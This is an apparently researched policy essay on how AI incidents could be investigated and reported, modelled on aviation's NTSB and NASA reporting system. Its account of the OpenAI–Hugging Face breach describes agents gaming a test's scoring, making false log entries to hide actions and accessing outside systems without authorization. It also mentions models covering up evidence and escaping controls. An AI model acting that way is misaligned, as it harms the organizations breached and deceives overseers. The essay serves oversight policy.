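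The terms, agreed on 29 July, set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The terms did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or how training had produced the behaviour.

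This selection affected which causes could be found. The researchers found that many of the test's tasks, 30 to 40 percent by its creators' estimate, were impossible to solve in the intended way, and that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That finding is useful, but it concerns the test, whereas an NTSB investigator who learned that a pilot had faced an impossible situation would also ask how the airline had trained the pilot.

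OpenAI gave the researchers generous access for a review it could have declined to allow. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The visiting researchers' own check found that the agents in those transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

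But about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the researchers could not run that model. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not collect it themselves. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of each action soon enough, so the researchers had to estimate the times. Many transcripts had gaps. About 7 percent contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions, and the researchers could not rule out subtler false entries.

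The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught errors in its analysis and warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

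OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It removed some context about how the prototype had been trained and used. The researchers could still say whether OpenAI had cut anything important without an agreed explanation, and they said it had not.

Representative Greg Casar wrote in a letter to Sam Altman, quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. That criticism is fair, but the review did change the public account of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that their cheating would pass as legitimate work. OpenAI let them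 publish this less flattering explanation.

The greater weakness is that OpenAI could limit what the review covered. In July, J. B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that the public particularly needed to know what happened after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion but before OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI set the review period to end on 13 July, which excluded those days. In its own 37-page report, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims.

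### Who has to act on the findings

Nobody has to act on the review by Wijk and colleagues. The review did not cover OpenAI's remedies, so the company had no outside recommendations to accept or refuse. OpenAI said that two of its own bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, would consider the incident. By contrast, the FAA can reject the NTSB's advice, but it has to do so in writing, and the NTSB can publicly call the answer unacceptable.

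Congress tried to get more information. A House request gave OpenAI until 24 August to hand over its internal incident logs, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, alleging that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and had let the tests continue. The outside review could not settle this because, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, it did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the conduct. Altman declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Krishnan's (2026) *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

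Congressional committees can be effective investigators. The House committee's work on the MAX uncovered much of what is known about Boeing's internal decisions. But the inquiry took 18 months, and accident investigators had already explained why the aircraft crashed. A committee investigating an AI company has no such findings to start from, and may have few staff who can interpret a model's transcripts.

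Lawsuits are another way to get evidence. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. The group alleges that the breach violated the state's computer-access law, and it seeks an order against further unauthorized access rather than money. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

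Section 1154(b) does not cover a private review, so people who sue an AI company for damages could try to use the reviewers' conclusions as evidence. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to narrow what reviewers may examine and publish. Nothing suggests that this explains OpenAI's terms, but a company's lawyers could reasonably worry about it. Giving an official board's conclusions the same protection as the NTSB's would reduce that worry, and victims could still use the underlying facts.

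### What evidence an AI investigator would need

A developer can delete an AI agent's working environment within seconds of a task ending, whereas aircraft wreckage remains until somebody moves it. A duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to specify what to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document; and its reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools.

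In July 2026 METR published a more demanding list for cases in which an agent acts against its developer's intentions. As The Decoder summarizes it, outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Combining the two proposals with the difficulties that Wijk and colleagues encountered suggests that a developer should keep:

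- The exact version of every model involved, including research models. OpenAI encrypted its prototype and restricted access to it after the breach. This preserved the model but left the reviewers unable to question it.
- Complete transcripts with the time of each action. Without times, it is hard to establish which agent started something and which ones copied it.
- A separate copy of the logs that the agents cannot reach. METR argued in October that monitoring tools need the same protection as other critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.
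- The instructions, tools and safeguards in use at the time. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, for example.
- Records of training, including the data and what the developer rewarded the model for.
- The alerts that staff received and what they did about them, which would help to answer Hawley's question about what OpenAI knew.

Someone investigating an AI incident would have one advantage over the NTSB, which cannot fly a lost aircraft again. Researchers can put a preserved model back into a similar situation many times and see how often it misbehaves. They can also change one thing at a time. METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, although this would mean retraining at least part of the model.

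These experiments matter because the same action can have very different causes. A model that deletes a file may be trying to sabotage a project, or it may have misread its instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for "model forensics", which means investigating why a model did something alarming. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found innocent explanations. An early verdict could therefore overstate the danger as easily as understate it.

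Developers have reasonable objections to so much access. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which would tie up engineers and computers. Giving outsiders access to a powerful model is also a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. These objections support strict rules on where investigators work and what they can take away, but they don't justify letting the developer choose which questions they investigate.

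Storage is a problem too, since a single transcript from the July incident could run to millions of words. For decades, aviation accepted a compromise in which cockpit voice recorders commonly kept only the last two hours of sound, and the duty to preserve the recording began when something went wrong. An AI developer could keep full logs for a fixed period and stop deleting them as soon as it had a reportable incident. The period would have to be long, because OpenAI took at least a week to realize it had a reportable incident.

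### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its possible successors

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB before. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported that a 2021 executive order by President Biden called for a board modelled on the NTSB to review serious cyberattacks. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board was part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its part-time members came from government agencies and private companies, and it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. It still produced a severe report in 2024, blaming a breach of Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by the company.

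The board was weak because it depended on the administration's support. In 2023 DHS drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have given the board a permanent basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of DHS's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed campaign against US telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. The NTSB, by contrast, exists by statute, so a president cannot abolish it by order.

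Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would each create an investigative board. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November by Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps to defend government networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board would find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend improvements, but could not regulate, enforce rules or assign liability. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, had proposed a separate five-member board in September. That board could subpoena evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's approval, according to SC Media's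 *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

| Body | Where it sits | Power to demand evidence | What it investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Independent agency, set up by statute | Yes, including subpoenas | Civil aviation accidents and other transport accidents |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to January 2025 | Homeland Security, by executive order | No | Major cyberattacks chosen for review |
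| ROOT CAUSE Act board, proposed | CISA, by statute | Rules on access to information; press accounts mention no subpoena power | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, after a majority vote |
| Markey's board, proposed | Independent agency, by statute | Yes, subpoenas | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight |

The ROOT CAUSE Act would give its board no enforcement power, but the NTSB has none either. The board's position inside CISA is a bigger concern. If attackers exploited a weakness that CISA had failed to warn about, the board would have to criticize the agency that housed it. Congress solved this problem for the NTSB in 1974. Markey's bill would avoid it too, and would require its board to examine failures in government oversight as well as in companies.

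After the Hugging Face breach, a standing board with subpoena power could also have demanded OpenAI's records for the days after 13 July and questioned the staff who saw the early warnings. Without that power, the board might depend on the company's cooperation, much as Wijk and colleagues did, but it could still write its own questions and publish its own conclusions.

Both proposals cover only cyber incidents. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, or gave dangerous advice to thousands of patients, neither board would clearly have authority to find out why. Arnold and Llerena propose a broader federal body for serious AI incidents of any kind. It would open an investigation only when an incident met defined triggers, stay within the facts of that incident, and protect confidential information by law. Clear triggers would also reduce the risk, present in the ROOT CAUSE Act,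 that a divided board could vote not to investigate a politically awkward case.

Lau and colleagues report that in November some House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI failures. The caucus might brief Congress faster after the next incident, but it has no power to secure evidence. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

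## Public records of failure and harms that leave no record

Those uninvolved in an accident, such as other airlines and manufacturers, can often learn the most from its investigation. In aviation's early decades, they usually couldn't read the findings. In 1931, public grief over the football coach Knute Rockne's death in a plane crash forced the US Department of Commerce to release all its accident reports for the first time, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology.

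Anyone can open an NTSB docket, the online file of factual reports and evidence that investigators considered in an accident. The NTSB's *Accident Data* contains downloadable records of US civil aviation accidents going back to 1962. Since May 2026, the board's public dashboard has also shown the causes and contributing factors that investigators identified (NTSB, 2026).

### From counts to rates

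To measure how dangerous flying is, analysts need to account for the flights that landed safely as well as the crashes. They calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use in which those failures occurred, usually measured in flights or flight hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) therefore covers departures and flight hours as well as accidents.

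Accident rates and death counts can move in opposite directions. The airline association IATA counted 1.32 accidents per million flights worldwide in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, but deaths rose to 394, mostly because of two major accidents, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Rates also show how kinds of flying differ. In 2024 the major US airlines had no deaths on board, while general aviation, which is mostly private flying, had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*.

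The 737 MAX had crashed twice in about half a million flights when regulators grounded it, or about four times per million flights. IATA's figure of 1.32 accidents per million flights is lower, even though it includes accidents that killed nobody.

An accident rate also depends on which events it includes. According to the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews*, the board counts crashes caused by sabotage, suicide or terrorism but leaves them out of its accident rates. That makes sense for aircraft, because a hijacking is little evidence of whether the design is sound. An AI developer that excluded deliberate misuse from its rate would leave out much of the harm its framework is supposed to prevent.

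### Reports of defects

Manufacturers must also report some problems that have not caused a crash. Under section 21.3 of the FAA's rules, the holder of a type certificate has 24 hours to report any defect that it "determines" has led to one of a list of dangerous events, including fires and interference with the normal control of the aircraft (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, reproduces the rule in a training paper. Airlines must also report failures in service, submitting each day's reports within the next 96 hours (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The airlines' reports include the aircraft's identification number, the flight number and what the crew did about the problem. The FAA puts these reports in a database that the public can search.

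The word "determines" leaves much to the manufacturer's judgment. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors that measure the angle of the nose to the airflow disagreed. MCAS relied on one of those sensors. Boeing decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

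### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The NTSB found that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines' pilots.

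The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, then decided that it would work better if another agency received the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. It has no power to punish pilots, and it does not give the FAA anything that could identify a person in a report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what a pilot who broke a rule gets in return. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his or her licence if four conditions hold:

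- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN development official, describes using the system. Another transmission drowned out part of an instruction from air traffic control, and he flew into the corner of some restricted airspace, thinking he had permission. No harm resulted, but the same wording and interference could have put another pilot in the path of an airliner, and without his report nobody would have had a reason to look into it.

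Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a report describes a continuing danger, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. An analyst may call the person who filed the report to clarify details. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the part of the form with that person's name and destroys the original.

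NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days, and has issued over 8,150 alerts. Anyone can search its online database or read its monthly newsletter, but only about 7 percent of reports reached the database in 2018, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. NASA does not verify the reports, according to *ASRS Database Online*. They also can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because an increase might mean that people made more mistakes or that they were more willing to admit them. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

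Even unverified reports can help outsiders ask better questions. Days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the Dallas Morning News searched the database and found complaints about the MAX that US pilots had filed since the Lion Air crash. Some described the nose dropping soon after the autopilot came on. MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so these pilots had probably encountered something else. But another pilot had called the flight manual "criminally insufficient", a complaint about the gap in the manual that Boeing and the FAA had created.

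### AI incident databases

The best-known public records of AI failures rely mainly on the press. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news stories, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news reports.

Both are useful for finding examples, but neither can include a failure before a journalist learns of it. Their totals are also hard to interpret. If reported incidents doubled in a year, AI might have become more dangerous, people might have used it twice as much, or journalists might have become more interested in it. Developers don't publish regular counts of tasks or hours of use that would let outsiders tell these explanations apart.

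Robotaxis are an exception among AI systems because their operators record miles. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* reports that by February 2026 Waymo's vehicles had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, or one per 100 million miles. The rate on US roads was 1.1 in 2025. Two deaths are far too few to establish that Waymo's cars are safer, but an analyst can calculate how uncertain the comparison is. For an AI agent that writes software or browses the web, it is not obvious whether to count tasks, hours or single actions, and the choice could change which model looks safer.

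People who notice a problem with an AI system often don't know whom to tell. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* surveys 12 prominent reporting systems and presents a prototype that would send a single report to every relevant developer and database. Some organizations have agreed to receive its reports, but others are not yet connected.

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses that could have, but acknowledges that this definition may not be workable as it stands. A near miss is easy to recognize when two aircraft pass too close together, but harder when a model gives someone part of a dangerous recipe and nobody knows what that person does next.

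### What the laws require developers to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines that an incident has happened.

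SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include deaths and injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if the deception category applied, which is debatable. By contrast, an airline must tell the NTSB about a flight-control failure even if the aircraft lands safely.

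The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm, including serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within fifteen. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so no deadline applies if it never finds out.

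In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a national reporting bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report certain incidents to the Department of Commerce. These include attempts by models to evade human oversight or get around safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). This definition would fit the events of 2026 better than California's, since it doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

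The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Mark Warner, would make reporting of AI incidents voluntary. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could report confirmed or suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST would have to open a public database within a year. NIST would give all reports of one event the same identifier to prevent double counting, and would identify causal factors such as the model, how a company deployed it and whether someone misused it.

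Warner's bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, so a near miss could qualify. It keeps the original submissions confidential and requires NIST to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, though the developer could not veto publication. But the reporting section has no equivalent of the FAA's promise to waive penalties, so a company may see little to gain by reporting a failure that nobody else has noticed.

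| Scheme | What sets it off | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for urgent cases | Anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
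| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No general duty to publish reports |
| Moran's bill | Evasion of oversight, stolen weights, threats to public safety | 7 days from discovery | Department of Commerce | Congress hears of the gravest cases within 48 hours |
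| Warner's bill | Events that materially increase risk | None, reporting is voluntary | NIST | Anonymized public database |

These rules could give officials a much fuller picture than the press has. They do less to warn a rival developer whose model might fail in the same way next month. California's yearly summary, for example, will combine incidents without identifying the companies, and may appear long after the models in it have been replaced. A summary like that would not have helped TWA's pilots, who needed to hear about one particular approach within six weeks.

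### SAFE and the question of a neutral host

A group of technology companies wants to pass on such warnings without waiting for legislation. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential reporting system for which they cite ASRS as a model. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors to the draft from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, which had two of the year's most important sets of incidents to report.

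Members would report an AI system that accesses another organization's systems without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an initial confidential report would be due within four business days, a preliminary public account within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would have to tell affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

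Under the draft, members would have to report an incident even if it might have happened because their agent believed that a real company's network was part of a simulation.

Accascina thinks the comparison with ASRS is sound, except that SAFE lacks an important feature, an independent public body to run it. Pilots trust ASRS because NASA runs it and has no airline to protect and no power to punish them. SAFE would depend on its participating organizations, with governments admitted only as "non-controlling observers". He worries that companies close to the leading AI markets would decide what counts as an incident, and that the categories would be hard to change once the system was running. He proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company involved can review.

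The Linux Foundation says SAFE should be neutral, with no single vendor or industry segment controlling its findings. Independent governance could partly answer Accascina. But the FAA's experience supports him. It already had a reporting programme and still thought pilots would report more to an outside agency.

SAFE also lacks a strong incentive to report. It offers no formal protection from lawsuits or penalties, as Axios points out, and the alliance is relying on companies to share information as they already do about cybersecurity threats. But in cybersecurity, companies usually share what attackers did to them, while under SAFE they would also have to report what their own agents did to others.

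Granting AI companies immunity would be a poor copy of the aviation system. ASRS protects individuals who make honest mistakes. It excludes accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the NTSB and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. An AI agent's break-in to a hospital's network is closer to an accident than to Accascina's brief detour into restricted airspace. A better adaptation would let an engineer at an AI company report a near miss confidentially to a public body, while the company remained legally responsible for any harm.

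### Four ways a failure stays hidden

The public learns of an AI failure only if someone notices it, traces it to the model and reports it, and whoever receives the report publishes it. A failure can stay hidden at any of these steps, and the remedies differ for each.

A company may not notice the harm its models cause. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look. If Anthropic did not yet know in April what its models had done, a duty to report within 15 days would have achieved nothing then, because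 Anthropic would first have needed better monitoring to detect the breaches.

An organization may notice the damage but not connect it to an AI model. In the Anthropic case, a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems after it appeared in PyPI, a public code library. The owners of those systems could have found the package but had little reason to suspect an AI evaluation. Developers can misread the evidence too. Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, recalls that researchers at Alibaba first took suspicious network traffic for an ordinary security incident. They identified their own agent, ROME, as the source only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records. Flores contrasts this with air traffic control, where radar can show an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it.

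A company that knows what happened may not report it, or may leave out the worst part. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* recounts that Cruise's crash report omitted the dragging. The omission came out, Cruise lost its operating permit, and General Motors eventually shut the company down. Because the accident happened on a city street and badly injured someone, Cruise was much more likely to be contradicted than a developer that fails to report that its agent copied a few files from a server.

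The EU's rules don't require the Commission to publish incident reports, so even an honest and prompt report may never become public. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone reproduce the escape. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell a year with no incidents from a year with many confidential ones.

One case can involve several of these delays. In June 2026, an AI system gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody discovered the access until August, and the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened. A duty to notify the government could have shortened the 10 to 40 days that followed the discovery, but only better detection could have shortened the time before it.

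All of these cases eventually became public, so they can't show how many others have not become public. They also probably overrepresent cyber incidents, because computers keep logs and an intrusion usually has an identifiable victim. If a model gave useful advice to someone planning a poisoning, the police might never think to ask for the conversation.

### Harm without an incident

All of these systems would miss some harms even if everyone were honest, because those harms don't consist of incidents. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is an example. A lonely person might talk to one every evening, see friends a little less often and be worse off after a year, although no single conversation was harmful. That person would have no incident to report, and an investigator would have no date to start from.

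In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed at the time. The figure is a proper rate, with users as the measure of exposure, but OpenAI defined the signs, searched the conversations and chose to publish the result. Attachment is also not necessarily harmful, since some of these people might have been lonelier without the chatbot.

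Researchers have to compare groups of people to find out whether chatbots cause this kind of harm. In a trial published in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with diet and air pollution, and they deal with it through long studies of large populations. Similar studies of chatbots would need usage data that belong to the developers.

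Aviation safety is a less useful guide to diffuse harms. Airliners can also cause them, through noise and pollution, but the NTSB doesn't investigate those harms and ASRS wasn't built to find them.

### What public silence is worth

People sometimes take the lack of a known disaster as evidence that a developer's safeguards work. That evidence is stronger when the public would have been more likely to hear of a disaster. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

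Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody notices a serious failure, a 50% chance that they then trace it to the model, a 50% chance that the company then reports it, and a 60% chance that the report then becomes public. The public would hear of about one such failure in eleven (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09).

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a serious failure has occurred, and then hears nothing. Either a failure occurred and stayed hidden, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.182, or there was no failure, with a probability of 0.8. Assuming that nobody publicizes a failure that didn't happen, the revised estimate is 0.182 ÷ (0.182 + 0.8), or about 18.5 percent, which is only slightly below the original 20 percent.

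An event as conspicuous as an airliner crash might have a 99 percent chance of being publicized. The same lack of reports would then lower the estimated probability that one had occurred from 20 percent to about 0.25 percent.

| Assumption | Chance that a failure becomes public | Estimate after silence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original four chances | 9% | 18.5% |
| Company always reports what it has traced | 18% | 17.0% |
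| Company always reports and the report always becomes public | 30% | 14.9% |
| Each of the four steps works 90% of the time | 66% | 7.9% |
| Airliner crash | 99% | 0.25% |

On these numbers, the estimate would be only 14.9 percent even if everyone fully obeyed a law on reporting and publication, because the law could not make anyone notice a failure or trace it. Making every step fairly reliable would raise the estimate more than making two of them perfect.

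A lack of public reports is better evidence against frequent serious failures than against a single one. If ten had occurred, each with an independent 9 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one came out would be about 61 percent. But the failures may not be independent. If all ten happened at a company that didn't check its agents' logs, they could all have stayed hidden for that reason.

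## What fast release cycles do to learning from experience

A failure-free record is stronger evidence the longer it lasts, but a frontier model's successor usually arrives soon. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017, just over five years later. Airlines buy such aircraft expecting to fly them for decades. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, about twelve weeks later, on 1 September. Export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two of those weeks. Anthropic released its Opus models at a similar pace, with Opus 5 coming out in July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

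Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the top model on its Capabilities Index, a score combining many tests, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Customers can keep using a model after it loses the lead, so this figure understates how long models stay in service. But people always have the least experience with the newest model, which is the most likely to have a dangerous new ability.

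### How much failure-free use would prove an aircraft safe

Suppose a dangerous failure happens at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour is independent. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is e^(−rn). If r were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. After n failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "confidence" here means only that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time.

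To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. At the same rate per aircraft, the roughly 22,000 certified jets that *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) counted worldwide would take about 45 years. But nobody could simply pool their hours, because the bound on the failure rate doesn't hold across dissimilar designs, as *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on the safety of space habitats, points out.

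Flight testing before certification falls far short of this. It might amount to about 1,000 flights, which on their own would rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an airline with ten flights a day could lose an aircraft about once a month.

Testing can support more modest claims. The software engineer Martyn Thomas calculated on a safety mailing list that about 200 days of testing would show, with 99 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours. But the tests must resemble real use and catch every failure. Thomas (2020) adds in *What do we know about software reliability?* that testing has to start again after any change to the software, unless someone formally demonstrates that the change cannot affect reliability.

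### Downer's explanation: stable designs and long experience

Airliners have an excellent safety record. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the limits of tests and models should make such reliability impossible, yet airliners appear to achieve it. He called this puzzle "The Aviation Paradox" in a 2017 article.

Downer's argument starts from what philosophers call the problem of relevance. Every test leaves out some features of the real world, and testers can't be sure that those features don't matter. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for instance, left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would also set off. The problem grows as the reliability target rises. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that engineers who want a system to fail once in 100,000 hours instead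 of once in 10,000 have to allow for conditions ten times as rare. Eventually they reach conditions that nobody thought to test.

Some accidents therefore come from beliefs that were reasonable but false. Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. The aluminium had fatigued because of a particular combination of manufacturing imperfections, rivet pattern and salty air. Boeing's designers had never tried that combination, even in the tests they ran for the regulator.

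Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, attributes much of aviation's safety to the industry's habits of investigating accidents in great detail and continuing to build very similar aircraft, so that the lessons still apply. He calls the second habit "innovative restraint". It costs manufacturers money, because they have to delay or give up new materials and technologies that might have given them a competitive advantage.

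If Downer is right, an AI industry could copy aviation's tests, standards and paperwork and still not get the same results. It would also need decades of failures to learn from, and designs that changed slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant.

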